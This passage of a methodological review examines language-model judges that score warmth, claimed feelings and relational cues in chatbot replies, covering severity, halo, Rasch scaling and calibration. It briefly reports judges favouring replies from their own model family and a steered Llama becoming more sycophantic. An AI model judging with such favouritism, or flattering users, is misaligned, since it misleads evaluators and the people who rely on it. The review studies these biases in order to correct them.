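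All twelve correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56, but the gap between the most lenient and the most severe judge was 219 points. Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation, yet its scores were still 147 points too low on average. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of error because adding the same number to every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

The human scores came from essay-correction websites that don't identify their raters, so they may be a poor standard for deciding whether a judge scores too low. This doesn't affect the 219-point gap, which is between judges. The English essays allow a better comparison with people because two trained raters scored each one. The two raters' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned 15–33% of it. Comparing the extremes of eleven judges with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, so Sunkavalli also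 compared standard deviations. By that measure, the judges' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'.

The judges' severity also varied with the instructions. When Sunkavalli reworded them, the order of the judges from lenient to severe stayed nearly the same in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed much more in English (0.56).

A judge's severity can also vary across a scale. On the Brazilian essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 below them for the strongest. Some of this is a statistical artefact, because an essay is more likely to land in the top fifth if its human rater was generous. Sunkavalli controlled for this on the four sets of English essays by using one human rater's scores to sort them and the other's as the standard. On two sets, the gap between weak and strong essays was still narrower in the judges'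 scores than in the human scores, but the third set showed no such effect and the fourth showed the reverse.

#### Changes of version

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays, and the average score shifted each time:

| Change | Shift in average score (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
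| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The shifts don't follow a trend, since successive updates to Claude Sonnet moved scores in opposite directions. Agreement with people also changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that only severity would shift. The provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 during the study, so that model never scored the English essays.

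#### Halo

Halo occurs when a rater's overall impression affects their scores for separate attributes. To measure it, Sunkavalli adjusted for each essay's overall quality and each judge's severity, then checked whether the judge's scores on different criteria were still correlated. The planned comparison suggested slightly more halo in the model judges than in trained people, with an average correlation of 0.26 compared with 0.15. But the model judges had scored Brazilian essays, while the people had scored English ones.

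The result reversed when the judges and human raters scored the same English essays on the same criteria. On one set, the judges' median halo value was 0.19, while the human raters' values were 0.36 and 0.47. On another, the judges' median was 0.37, and the human raters' values were 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli ran this second comparison only after seeing the first result and regards the question as unresolved. The human raters' values also changed considerably with the method of calculation, so halo figures from different studies shouldn't be compared.

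#### What the remedies fixed

Asking about each criterion in a separate call cut the median halo among six cheaper judges from 0.31 to 0.16. Repeating calls made the scores more stable but no more accurate.

Correcting a judge's average with 100 human-scored essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160, and also adjusting the spread of the judge's scores reduced it to 154. Most of the error remained because the judges and the people also disagreed about individual essays. With a pass mark of 600 and no correction, 56% of all essays had a passing human score but a failing score from Nova Lite. The correction reduced this share to 10%, but the share that Nova Lite wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of all results were still wrong.

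Sunkavalli suggests detecting a change in the judge's version by having it rescore a fixed set of essays. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

### How far the audit carries over to social cues

Sunkavalli limits the findings to essays, and the numbers shouldn't be applied to other kinds of text. Severity differed between the Brazilian and English essays, and between scoring five criteria and giving one overall mark. A correction based on essay scores would therefore be no use for ratings of warmth, and one based on warmth ratings might not suit ratings of claimed feelings.

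The types of error probably carry over, since a judge scoring warmth also has to decide how strong a cue must be to score a 3 or a 4. There is already some evidence that judges differ in severity when they score relational behaviour. In the companion study, GPT-5 gave higher overall scores than Claude Sonnet 4.6 for all six versions, by 0.2 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. In *CoMPASS*, one judge rarely gave a 0. When the labels are yes-or-no, a more severe judge reports lower frequencies.

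Halo effects may well be worse for social cues than for grammar and argument, which are fairly distinct. Warmth, empathy and validation overlap, and a single phrase such as "I'm so sorry, that sounds awful" can raise all three scores. If a judge scores every cue in one call, rating a reply as friendly could also lead it to overrate the reply's relational framing. Using a separate call for each cue is a sensible precaution, though nobody seems to have tested how much it helps with these cues.

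In studies that track a chatbot over time, switching the judge from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 could by itself make the chatbot's warmth appear to change, so researchers should rescore a fixed set of replies with each new judge.

### Favouring one's own family

A judge's severity can also depend on who wrote the text. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave unnaturally high scores to their own text. If this also happens with warmth, a judge could rank the models it scores in the wrong order, and correcting its average score wouldn't fix the ranking. The disclosure study by Kwok and colleagues could have this problem because its three judges also scored their own replies.

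A judge may give its own family high scores because the replies deserve them, so a fairer test of favouritism is whether its lead over other judges is larger for its own family than for other models. The companion study's published averages allow a small test of this. On average, GPT-5 scored the two versions of GPT-3.5 about 0.4 points higher than Claude did, and the gap was about the same for the other four versions. This shows no sign of favouritism, but GPT-3.5 is much older than GPT-5 and both versions had been prompted to adopt a personality, so GPT-5 may have had little of its own style to favour.

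Kohli's results suggest that choosing judges from different developers only partly protects against shared errors. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same developer and at 0.39 between models from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Judges from different developers could therefore share a preference for the style most chatbots have in common.

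### How many points a scale should have

Li and colleagues compared three scales by having their judges and students rate 150 items on each. The items came from six benchmarks, including tests of toxicity, moral choices and chatbot answers:

| Scale | Agreement between the judges' and students' averages (ICC) | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
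| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The 0–5 scale did slightly better than the others overall. For open-ended chatbot answers, which are closest to the replies discussed here, 0–10 did best (0.570, compared with 0.517 for 0–5 and 0.470 for 0–100). Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the study compares the ranges of the scales rather than how many steps they have.

Choi and colleagues had seven judges rate conversational replies for naturalness, coherence and engagement on scales of 3, 5 and 7 points. They measured reliability, meaning how precisely the scores separate the texts. For naturalness, it ranged across judges from 0.57 to 0.87 with three points, from 0.91 to 0.95 with five and from 0.81 to 0.95 with seven. Reliability on the other criteria also improved with five points, and seven brought no consistent further gain. However, a longer scale can improve this kind of reliability without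 bringing the judges' ratings any closer to people's.

Some questions need only two levels. In pilot studies, Subasic and colleagues found that people treated a reply as either reasonable or not and struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable. The researchers therefore used a yes-or-no scale for reasonableness. They also cut the scale for similarity of style from five levels to three because people found five confusing. The raters in these pilots were human, and there still seems to be no direct comparison of yes-or-no and graded judging by models on the same social cues.

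For now, it is reasonable to ask first whether a cue is present, then rate its intensity on about five levels, each with a written description. Researchers should keep whatever scale they choose. When Li and colleagues had the same judges score chatbot answers on all three scales, the average agreement between a judge's own scores was 0.74, and for Mistral 7B it was only 0.48. A 4 out of 5 in one study therefore can't be treated as an 8 out of 10 in another, even if the same model gave both scores.

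## Putting scores from different models on one scale

An average warmth score of 3.8 out of 5 depends on the judge as well as the chatbot. To compare chatbots, researchers need scores that don't depend on which judge gave them and that mean the same thing for every chatbot. A judge's severity is fairly easy to correct if people have scored some of the same texts. It is harder to show that a 4 means the same thing for two chatbots with different writing habits.

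Suppose two laboratories each measure one chatbot's warmth, using different judges. Both judges also score a shared set of anchor texts, to which people have given an average of 3.1. The figures are invented:

| Target model | Judge | Average warmth | Judge's average for the anchor texts | Correction | Corrected warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Lenient | 3.8 | 3.5 | −0.4 | 3.4 |
| Q | Strict | 3.4 | 2.7 | +0.4 | 3.8 |

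P seems warmer before we correct for the judges' severity, but Q seems warmer afterward. We can't tell this from the uncorrected averages, because a high score can come from a lenient judge or a warm chatbot. If the same judge had scored both chatbots, the correction would have moved both averages by the same amount and kept their order. Severity therefore matters most when researchers compare studies or switch judges partway through one.

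### The many-facet Rasch model

Subtracting the same number from every score is only a rough correction, because severity has less effect near the ends of a scale. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre set out in 1989, handles this better. It describes how a rater chooses between two adjacent categories, such as 3 and 4:

ln (probability of the higher category ÷ probability of the lower) = *text* − *item* − *severity* − *threshold*

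- *Text* is how much of the cue the text contains. This is the score researchers want.
- *Item* is the difficulty of the question. "Does the reply express affection for the user?" is harder than "Is the reply friendly?", because it takes a warmer reply to get a high rating.
- *Severity* belongs to the rater. A severe rater needs a warmer text before choosing the higher category.
- *Threshold* is the difficulty of one particular step on the scale. The step from 4 to 5 should have a higher threshold than the step from 3 to 4.

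All four terms are measured in logits, the unit of log odds. If the text score is 1.0, the item difficulty is 0.2 and the threshold is 0, the right-hand side for a rater with a severity of −0.5 is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.5 − 0 = 1.3. When deciding between these two categories, this rater has odds of e^1.3, or about 3.7 to 1, of picking the higher one, which is a probability of 0.79. For a rater with a severity of 0.8, the terms add up to 0 and the probability is 0.50.

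We can extend the example to a five-point scale with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The lenient rater would then give this text 4.09 on average and the severe one 3.00. For a much warmer text with a score of 3.0, the averages would be 4.84 and 4.48. The raters differ by 1.3 logits in both cases, but the gap between their average ratings shrinks from 1.09 points to 0.36. A fixed correction that suited the first text would therefore be far too large for the second.

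When one rater compares two texts on the same item, the rater's severity cancels out and only the difference between the text scores remains. The comparison should therefore not depend on the rater. But this holds only if the ratings fit the model, which assumes, as double cancellation does, that warmth and severity combine additively.

### Rating the Raters

The closest precedent for a scale of this kind measures hate speech. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) described eight levels of speech about a group, from supportive messages to calls for genocide. They wrote ten questions to cover the range, and 11,143 crowdworkers used them to rate 50,070 social media comments.

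Each crowdworker rated 20 ordinary comments and six reference comments from different parts of the scale. Many people rated the same reference comments, which linked all the ratings into one network. Without those links, a severe rater who received hateful comments could look just like a lenient rater who received mild ones. Kennedy and colleagues argue that raters don't need to agree, provided each of them is self-consistent. The Rasch model uses the differences between severe and lenient raters to estimate each rater's severity.

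Sachdeva and Boudol's *Rating the Raters* (2026) tested how language models behave on this scale. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the same ten questions about up to 5,990 of the comments.

#### The models' own scale

The researchers first built a scale from the models' ratings alone and compared it with the human one. The two scales put the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916. They also spaced the milder questions, about respect, insults and attacks, similarly. But the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further up the models' scale than the human one, so a comment had to be more extreme before the models would agree with them.

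Two sets of scores can therefore have a high rank correlation and still differ on the most serious cases. A similar distortion in a scale for relational framing would matter to a regulator, because the regulator's limit would probably be near the top of the scale.

Several questions also had thresholds in the wrong order. Suppose the answers are "disagree", "neither" and "agree", with a threshold of 1 for the first step and −1 for the second. For a comment midway between the two thresholds, the probabilities of these answers are 42%, 16% and 42%. "Neither" is never the most likely answer, however mild or hateful the comment, so the raters are in effect answering yes or no.

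The thresholds for dehumanization, violence and genocide showed no overall order. The models still agreed closely with one another about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, so agreement alone can't show that a five-point scale has five working levels. People had trouble with these questions too, and the human scale reduces each of the three to two possible answers.

#### The models on the human scale

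Next, Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values from the human ratings and estimated each model's severity. All nine models were less severe than the median person, meaning they saw hatefulness more readily. GPT-5.4 was closest to that person at −0.18 logits, and Llama was furthest at −1.27. The difference of 1.09 logits means Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers were about three times GPT-5.4's. Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable ones tended to be more severe (*r* = 0.52).

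But one severity figure per model was not enough. The researchers tested whether each model was unusually strict or lenient on each question, and 30 of the 90 effects were significant. Every model was more likely than expected to call a comment hate speech, but most were less likely to call one dehumanizing, violent or genocidal. For example, about 75% of people thought a comment about violence against disabled people called for genocide, compared with 11% of the models. The researchers suggest that models read the severe questions more literally. If models do the same with claimed feelings, they might treat "I'm dying to see how it turns out" as a mere figure of speech when some readers would not.

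Severity also varied with the group a comment was about. Of 126 combinations of model and group, 82 showed a significant effect. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and they generally flagged comments about gay people less readily. Applying a single correction to each model would not remove these differences.

When the researchers reversed the order of the questions, four models became significantly more severe. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by almost half. Asking each question in a separate call mostly preserved the models' order of severity (a rank correlation of 0.854), but MiniMax M2.5's severity moved from −0.40 to −1.03. Separate calls are still a reasonable precaution against halo, but researchers who adopt them midway through a study need to estimate every judge's severity again.

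#### Why this doesn't settle the matter for warmth

Sachdeva and Boudol state that they tested the approach only on hate speech. People wrote all the comments, so the study couldn't examine whether a score means the same thing for different target models.

Hate speech may also be easier than warmth to place on a single scale. Almost everyone would rate a call for killing as more hateful than an insult, but it is less clear whether praise is warmer than concern. Raters can often judge a social media comment on its own, but they need to know what the user has just said to tell whether "That's wonderful news!" is warm or callous. The study shows which problems to look for in a scale of warmth, but such a scale would need its own questions and evidence.

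### Building a scale for each cue

Each of the four cues needs its own scale, so that the result is a cue profile and not a total. The first task is to write questions that cover the range from slight to extreme. Some candidates:

| Cue | Easier item | Harder item | Hardest item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Is the reply friendly? | Does it express care for the user? | Does it express affection for the user? |
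| Invented backstory | Does the reply claim a past? | Does it describe a particular event? | Does it name a person, place or date from that past? |
| Claimed feeling | Does the reply claim a mild feeling or preference? | Does it claim a strong emotion? | Does it describe being overwhelmed by one? |
| Relational framing | Does the reply present the exchange as shared work? | Does it promise lasting support? | Does it claim a close friendship or romance? |

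The questions about claimed feeling measure only strength, so researchers would have to rate literalness separately. The questions about relational framing measure closeness, while roles such as therapist or coach remain ungraded categories.

The Rasch model may not suit backstory. It assumes that answers are independent once we know the text's score and the rater's severity, but the answers about backstory depend on each other. A reply that describes an event from an invented past also claims to have a past, so a yes to the harder question guarantees a yes to the easier one. Counting the yes answers may work better.

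#### Who scores what

In the simplest design, every judge scores every reply on every item, which is practical when the judges are language models. People can't score thousands of replies each, but each person can score a different batch that includes some texts shared by all batches, as Kennedy and colleagues' raters did. The target models should all answer the same prompts, and raters shouldn't know which model wrote which reply.

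The anchor texts should cover the whole scale, come from many target models, and have several human ratings each. If they all came from one chatbot, a judge that scored only that chatbot too low would seem to score every model too low. Replies from Kirk and colleagues' steered Llama at known values of λ would also be useful, but λ describes overall relationship-seeking and can't replace human scores for each cue.

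#### How many anchors, and what they fix

Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, tested anchors on recorded conversations between strangers. The speakers' own survey answers provided a score for how successful each conversation had been. The researchers recommend 32 anchor conversations and a simple formula that gives a judge's scores the same average and spread as the human ones:

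corrected score = human average + (human spread ÷ judge's spread) × (score − judge's average)

"Spread" here means the standard deviation of scores on the anchors. If people's scores average 7 with a spread of 1 and a judge's average 6 with a spread of 2, the judge's 8 stays at 8 and its 4 becomes 6.

They then applied the corrections to 200 phone-style conversations in which a person booked or changed a flight with an AI system or a human agent. None of these had been used to fit the corrections. Before correction, the judges' score distributions for how human the agent sounded were 3.08 points apart on average. The formula reduced this gap to 0.61, and a line fitted to match the distributions more directly reduced it to 0.30.

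Some of that improvement may come simply from squeezing the scores together. The formula does this when a judge's scores are more spread out than people's, as when it reduced a four-point gap to two. If it squeezes every judge's scores, they end up closer to each other even if the judges still disagree about which agent sounded more human.

A shared scale lets us compare these judges' scores but doesn't make the scores accurate. The judges were poor at telling the agents apart. Given two conversations, the best judge picked the one with the more human-sounding agent 67.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for people. Always picking the shorter conversation would have been right 60.4% of the time.

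In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) found the same limit with a more flexible method. They match percentiles, so if 30% of a judge's scores are 3 or lower and 30% of the human scores are 2 or lower, the judge's 3 becomes a 2. They compared 17 correction methods on five datasets, and 14 significantly improved on the uncorrected scores. But the median rank correlation with people was 0.494 both before and after correction, because a correction that never reverses two scores can't fix the order in which a judge ranks the texts.

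Matching percentiles is safe only when people and judges have scored the same texts. *ActTraitBench* (2026) instead maps judges' scores for language models' personality traits onto the distribution of people's questionnaire answers about themselves. Even if every chatbot were warmer than every person, this mapping would give the least warm chatbot a low score on the human scale.

Thirty-two anchors may also be too few for some purposes. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), rescaling with fewer than about 40 human-scored items gave no reliable improvement. Sunkavalli recommends 30 to 100 for essays. A scale with several items per cue would probably need more, because severity can differ between items.

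#### Checking the fit

After fitting the model, researchers should check whether the item difficulties follow the intended order, whether the thresholds rise, and whether raters use every category. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which applies the Rasch model to ratings of summaries, also examines residuals, the differences between actual and predicted ratings. It fits the model to people and language models separately, a useful precaution because many similar models could outweigh the people in a combined analysis and set the scale.

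Large residuals can show where a scale is flawed. If some raters scored all replies containing a compliment lower than predicted and others scored them higher, the "warmth" scale would be mixing friendliness with flattery, and researchers should separate the two.

If the scale passes, researchers should have each new version of a judge rescore the anchor texts before they combine its scores with the old ones. If the judge's severity has changed by the same amount on every item, one correction is enough. If the judge has become stricter only about affection, the researchers need a new estimate for that item.

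### How far to trust a score out of 100

Some researchers ask a judge for a score from 0 to 100 and its confidence in that score, and can then discard low-confidence ratings. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) tested whether this confidence can be trusted, using eight models and 14 constructs, including politeness and hate speech. A score counted as correct if it was within a set distance of the human score, such as 10 points.

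The reported confidence was far from the actual accuracy. If a judge reports 90% confidence for 100 texts and is correct for 45 of them, the gap is 45 percentage points. GPT-5-mini's average gap was about 47 points, although its scores had the highest rank correlation with people's (0.605). A judge can therefore rank texts fairly well even when its confidence is a poor guide to how close its scores are to people's.

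Discarding uncertain ratings can therefore make estimates less accurate. In a case study of central bank minutes, Wang and colleagues estimated how strongly policy language followed inflation. The slope was 0.0855 with human labels and 0.0477 with scores from GPT-5-nano. Keeping only the model's high-confidence scores lowered it further, to 0.0261. In a comparison of chatbots, the same filter could remove more replies from one chatbot than from another and change the gap between their scores.

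The standard remedies adjust the reported confidence to match how often the judge is correct. They often reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to less than 3 points, but mostly by giving every score nearly the same confidence. If a judge is correct 20% of the time, reporting 20% for every text closes the gap completely but doesn't show which scores to trust.

Wang and colleagues instead train BERT, a small language model, on the judge's scores and confidence. If the judge puts a text in one of ten score bands with 70% confidence, BERT learns to give that band a probability of 0.7 and split the other 0.3 equally among the remaining nine. On average, this reduced the gap by about 43%, from 0.403 to 0.228. The Brier score, which averages the squared error of each probability, fell by 34%, from 0.376 to 0.248. For politeness, the construct closest to warmth, the gap fell from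 0.365 to 0.106.

But three of the four standard remedies tested did better on both measures. Platt scaling, one of the most common, brought GPT-5-nano's gap down to 0.023 and its Brier score to 0.161. BERT, however, doesn't need human scores for training, and its confidence may vary more usefully between texts. Sharing the leftover probability equally also ignores the order of the bands, because it treats a near miss and a score at the opposite end of the scale as equally likely.

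None of this corrects the scores for severity. A judge that always scores warmth 20 points too low could still have perfect confidence estimates if it put the chance of being within 10 points of the correct score near zero.

### The same meaning for every target model

A score may mean different things for different chatbots, even after correction for severity. *Position* (2025), which criticizes giving human personality tests to language models, calls measurement invariance necessary for valid comparisons between populations. Psychometricians check for it by looking for differential item functioning, which occurs when two groups with the same amount of a trait get different scores on an item.

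#### A phrase that a chatbot always uses

Suppose one chatbot begins 95% of its replies with "I'm so glad you asked!", including replies about spreadsheet errors. Another uses the phrase in 5% of its replies, nearly all of them to people who are upset. The phrase helps to predict whether the rest of the second chatbot's reply is warm, but it predicts almost nothing about the rest of the first chatbot's. A judge that relies on the phrase will overrate the first chatbot's warmth.

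Whether readers make the same mistake depends on what they have seen. Someone who reads one reply from each chatbot has no reason to treat the phrase differently from one chatbot to the other, but someone who has used the first chatbot for a month may have stopped noticing it. Researchers could show one group of raters a single reply and another group the same reply after ten others from the same chatbot. If the second group's ratings are lower than the first group's only for the chatbot that repeats itself, then the warmth of a reply read alone and warmth in regular use are different constructs and need separate scores.

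#### A judge that favours one chatbot

Another cause is a judge that is harsher on some models' replies than on others'. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, modelled this bias on the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, along with preferences for longer replies and for replies in a particular position. They estimated that GPT-4 favoured models from its own family by 0.411 logits, which multiplies the odds of preferring them by about 1.5. Correcting for all the biases changed the order of about one pair of models in ten (a Kendall's tau of 0.80).

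The favouritism estimate warrants caution because it has no confidence interval and the correction raised the affiliated models' scores, whereas removing favouritism should lower them. Having people score the same replies would give a clearer answer.

#### Testing item by item

Researchers can add a term to the Rasch model for each combination of item and chatbot, much as Sachdeva and Boudol did for judges and groups. A term of 0.7 logits would mean that the chatbot had about twice the expected odds of getting the higher rating on that item.

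However, the test is circular, because it compares target models at the same level of warmth but we need the items to measure that warmth. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with benchmarks in several languages, where the language itself affects how well models perform. Human-scored texts from each target model help because they provide an estimate of warmth that doesn't come from the judges.

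If only one or two items work differently across groups, researchers can estimate those items separately for each group and keep the rest in common. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) did this with a survey on AI agents in online dating, where two of the seven questions worked differently in the English version and the other language version. The original analysis found almost no difference between the language groups. Estimating the two questions separately showed that the English-language group was more receptive, but that its members had to be more receptive than the other group's members before they agreed with those questions. The two effects had cancelled out, and adding up the answers would have hidden both. Two chatbots with equal warmth totals could likewise differ in warmth if the warmer chatbot scored too low on one item.

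#### Prompts that draw out different cues

Some differences between chatbots are real and should not be corrected away. Imagine these average warmth scores, all from people:

| Target model | Replies to a lonely user | Replies to a user with a spreadsheet problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 4.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| S | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

Model R adapts its warmth to the user, and model S hardly does. R would rank first for warmth in a study with mostly lonely simulated users, but S would rank first if most users asked about spreadsheets, even with accurate ratings in both studies. The disclosure study by Kwok and colleagues suggests that this is a practical problem, since what users had revealed earlier changed how often some cues appeared.

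Researchers can distinguish this from a fault in the scale by having people score a sample from each cell of the table. If people and judges both find that R is much warmer to lonely users, the chatbot's behaviour has changed. If only the judges do, they may be reacting to the sad topic rather than the reply. Scores for each kind of user are more informative than one average, and anyone who reports an average needs to state the mix of prompts used.

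### What adjustment can't repair

A sceptic could object that these corrections only add precision to a vague idea. If researchers haven't decided whether warmth means friendliness, praise or concern, a corrected warmth score precisely measures an unknown mixture of them. Katoch and colleagues themselves say that correcting for known biases is necessary but not sufficient, and that someone still has to establish whether the result measures what it is meant to.

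The objection is right about adjustment. Ratings can fit the Rasch model well and still measure the wrong thing. If every judge mistook length for warmth, their ratings could still be consistent and their thresholds correctly ordered. Severity estimates wouldn't expose the error, because all the judges would share it.

Human-scored anchors could expose a judge that confuses length with warmth, as long as they include long, cold replies and short, warm ones. Choi and colleagues show how to distinguish a judge that uses a different scale from one that measures something else. For the coherence of summaries, their judges' estimates of quality rose steadily with human scores but at a different rate, so rescaling could help. For one measure of image quality, some judges' estimates flattened or fell as human scores rose, which rescaling can't correct if it preserves the order of the estimates.

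Writing items and predicting their order also makes a vague construct easier to test. A researcher who claims that affection is a stronger form of friendliness can check whether people rate affectionate texts as friendlier than other friendly texts. If some readers consistently find praise warmer than concern and others find the reverse, the two need separate questions.

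## What happens when cues appear together

Suppose a judge scores a thousand replies, and the scores for warmth and claimed feeling rise and fall together. The two cues may really occur together, because the model writes more warmly when it claims a feeling. Or the judge may give a claimed feeling a higher score because the rest of the reply is warm. We can't tell from the scores alone which is happening, or whether both cues together affect a reader more or less than the sum of their separate effects. People call all three "interaction", but each needs different evidence.

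### Cues in the same conversation

Ibrahim and colleagues looked for patterns between successive replies in AnthroBench's five-turn conversations. They noted which of the four categories of behaviour each reply contained, then paired every category in one reply with every category in the next. For example, if a reply contains a personhood claim and an internal state, and the next contains a personhood claim and relationship-building, that makes four transitions. For categories A and B, they calculated

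relative transition probability = P(B follows A) − P(B follows any reply)

When a reply showed human-like behaviour of any category, the replies that followed were more likely to show it too. The effect was strongest for internal states and physical embodiment, which are rarer than the other two categories. The researchers suggest that a rare behaviour may set a pattern for the rest of the conversation.

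The same result could also arise without any reply influencing the next. Suppose that in half of all conversations the user asks personal questions and the model claims a feeling in 40% of its replies, at random, while in the other half it never claims one. Claimed feelings would then appear in 20% of all replies but in 40% of those that follow a claimed feeling. AnthroBench's conversations could easily differ in this way, because its opening prompts target different categories and the simulated user can stay on one topic for five turns.

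The difference between rare and common cues may also arise partly because common cues have less room to increase. If relationship-building appears in 80% of replies, its probability can rise by at most 20 percentage points, while that of a category that appears in 5% can rise by up to 95.

To test whether a model's claim to have a feeling leads to more cues later in a conversation, researchers could copy the conversation just after the claim, delete the claim from one copy, and continue both with the same user message. If more cues then appeared in the version that kept the claim, the claim would be the cause.

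Kirk and colleagues come closer to showing cause, because they set the steering strength λ themselves. As they raised λ from −1.5 to 1.5, the steered Llama's average sycophancy score rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. Steering caused the increase, but this doesn't show that warmth makes a model sycophantic. If the relationship-seeking replies used to train the steering vector also agreed with users more, the vector would have captured both traits. Training a new vector on pairs of replies that differ in warmth but agree with the user equally would help separate them.

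Sycophancy rose steadily across the whole range of settings, including the part within ±1 that the main trials used, so people at higher settings in those trials probably also received more flattery. Some of the apparent effect of relationship-seeking on users may therefore come from being agreed with.

### Scores that contaminate each other

A rater's impression of one cue could influence how they score the others (a halo effect), making the scores correlate even if the cues were unrelated in the text. The annotators who checked labels for *Not What, But How* were told to judge each of the nine cues independently, since a reply could show any combination.

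Such an instruction can't fix overlapping definitions. The audit counts emotional appeal under emotions, and its definition of empathy includes whether the reply "evokes empathy". A touching reply may meet both definitions, so the two labels will tend to appear together even when people apply them carefully. HumT's correlation with warmth is similarly ambiguous because one language model produced both scores.

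Researchers can test whether one cue affects the score for another by putting the same sentence into different replies. "My sister had the same problem" implies the same personal history whether the rest of the reply is affectionate or curt. If raters give it a higher backstory score in the affectionate reply, the reply's warmth has affected the score. The test works less well for claimed feelings, because the surrounding text can legitimately change how literally a reader takes "I was worried about you".

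### Effects that don't add up

To study combined effects on readers, researchers need people to react to versions with each cue alone, with both cues and with neither. For warmth (*W*) and claimed feeling (*F*), each coded 0 if absent and 1 if present, a regression would be

rating = *b*₀ + *b*₁*W* + *b*₂*F* + *b*₃(*W* × *F*) + noise

The product *W* × *F* is 1 only when both cues are present. If *b*₃ is 0, the effects of the two cues add. With a base rating of 2, an increase of 1 from each cue alone, and a *b*₃ of −0.5, the version with both cues gets 3.5 instead of 4. Three cues need eight versions, and the regression has three products of two cues and one product of all three.

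In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) varied three chatbot cues in an experiment with 244 people. Each person labelled 20 images with help from a chatbot, which got the first 12 right and the last eight wrong. The chatbot then apologised and blamed dust, poor cooling and long working hours. It was either "AI-Bot-002" with a robot picture or "Jamie" with a human silhouette. It either expressed sadness and self-blame or stated the facts, and it either used emojis or didn't.

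Participants then rated whether the chatbot had a mind of its own, free will, consciousness, emotions and three similar attributes. The scale ran from 1 to 7, and each version had 30 or 31 raters. The middle column below starts from the mean with no cues and adds the effect of each cue on its own:

| Cues present | Predicted by adding | Observed mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.98 |
| Human identity | – | 2.97 |
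| Emotional expression | – | 3.64 |
| Emojis | – | 2.67 |
| Identity and emotion | 4.63 | 4.17 |
| Identity and emojis | 3.66 | 3.18 |
| Emotion and emojis | 4.33 | 4.49 |
| All three | 5.32 | 4.25 |

Individually, the cues add 0.99, 1.66 and 0.69 to the mean, so all three together would bring it to 5.32 if their effects were additive. The observed mean is 1.07 lower. In the regression, this difference is the sum of four interaction coefficients: −0.46 for identity × emotion, −0.48 for identity × emojis, +0.16 for emotion × emojis and −0.29 for the product of all three.

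#### Is the shortfall real?

All three cues had statistically significant effects on average, but the researchers report no tests of interactions for this outcome. A rough test using the published means and standard deviations gives the shortfall of 1.07 a standard error of about 0.58 and a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 2.2. The effects could therefore be additive, or the true shortfall could be twice the observed one.

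Pooling the versions gives a more precise test. The human identity added about 0.75 on average when the chatbot was unemotional and about 0.15 when it was emotional. The difference of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.31, so it is at the edge of significance. The pattern is almost the same with and without emojis. But these comparisons were chosen after seeing the means, and neither would stay significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

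#### Ceiling or redundancy

If the shortfall is real, it may be because some people refuse to credit any chatbot with much free will or consciousness, however it behaves. A ceiling effect, in which people want to give higher ratings than the scale allows, is less plausible. The predicted 5.32 is well below the maximum of 7, and 7 is about two standard deviations above the mean for the version with all three cues, so few people can have wanted to go higher.

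But a ceiling, hard or soft, should limit any combination that scores high enough. Emotion and emojis together had the highest mean, 4.49, and slightly exceeded their predicted total. Only the combinations that include the human identity fell short of their predicted totals. This fits redundancy better than a ceiling. Once a chatbot sounds upset about its working conditions, naming it Jamie may add little to what people have already inferred.

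Identity raised a chatbot's score by 0.43 on average, but the effect depended on the other cues. It added 0.99 when there were no other cues and about 0.5 when there was either emotion or emojis, and it lowered the score by 0.24 when there were both.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

Suppose people chat with a plain assistant for 10 minutes a day. Warm wording doubles this to 20 minutes, talk of friendship triples it to 30, and both together raise it to 60. The separate effects are 10 and 20 extra minutes, so adding them to the original 10 predicts 40, and the cues seem to amplify each other. On a logarithmic scale, however, multiplied effects add, so doubling and tripling account for the full sixfold increase and there is no interaction. Both analyses are correct, but the first measures effects in extra minutes and the second measures them as ratios.

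With minutes, we can at least say which question matters. With ratings, the distances between the points are partly a convention, so an interaction may be too. Take the four versions of Li and colleagues' chatbot without emojis:

| | Unemotional | Emotional | Unemotional, renumbered | Emotional, renumbered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Bot-002 | 1.98 | 3.64 | 0 | 1.7 |
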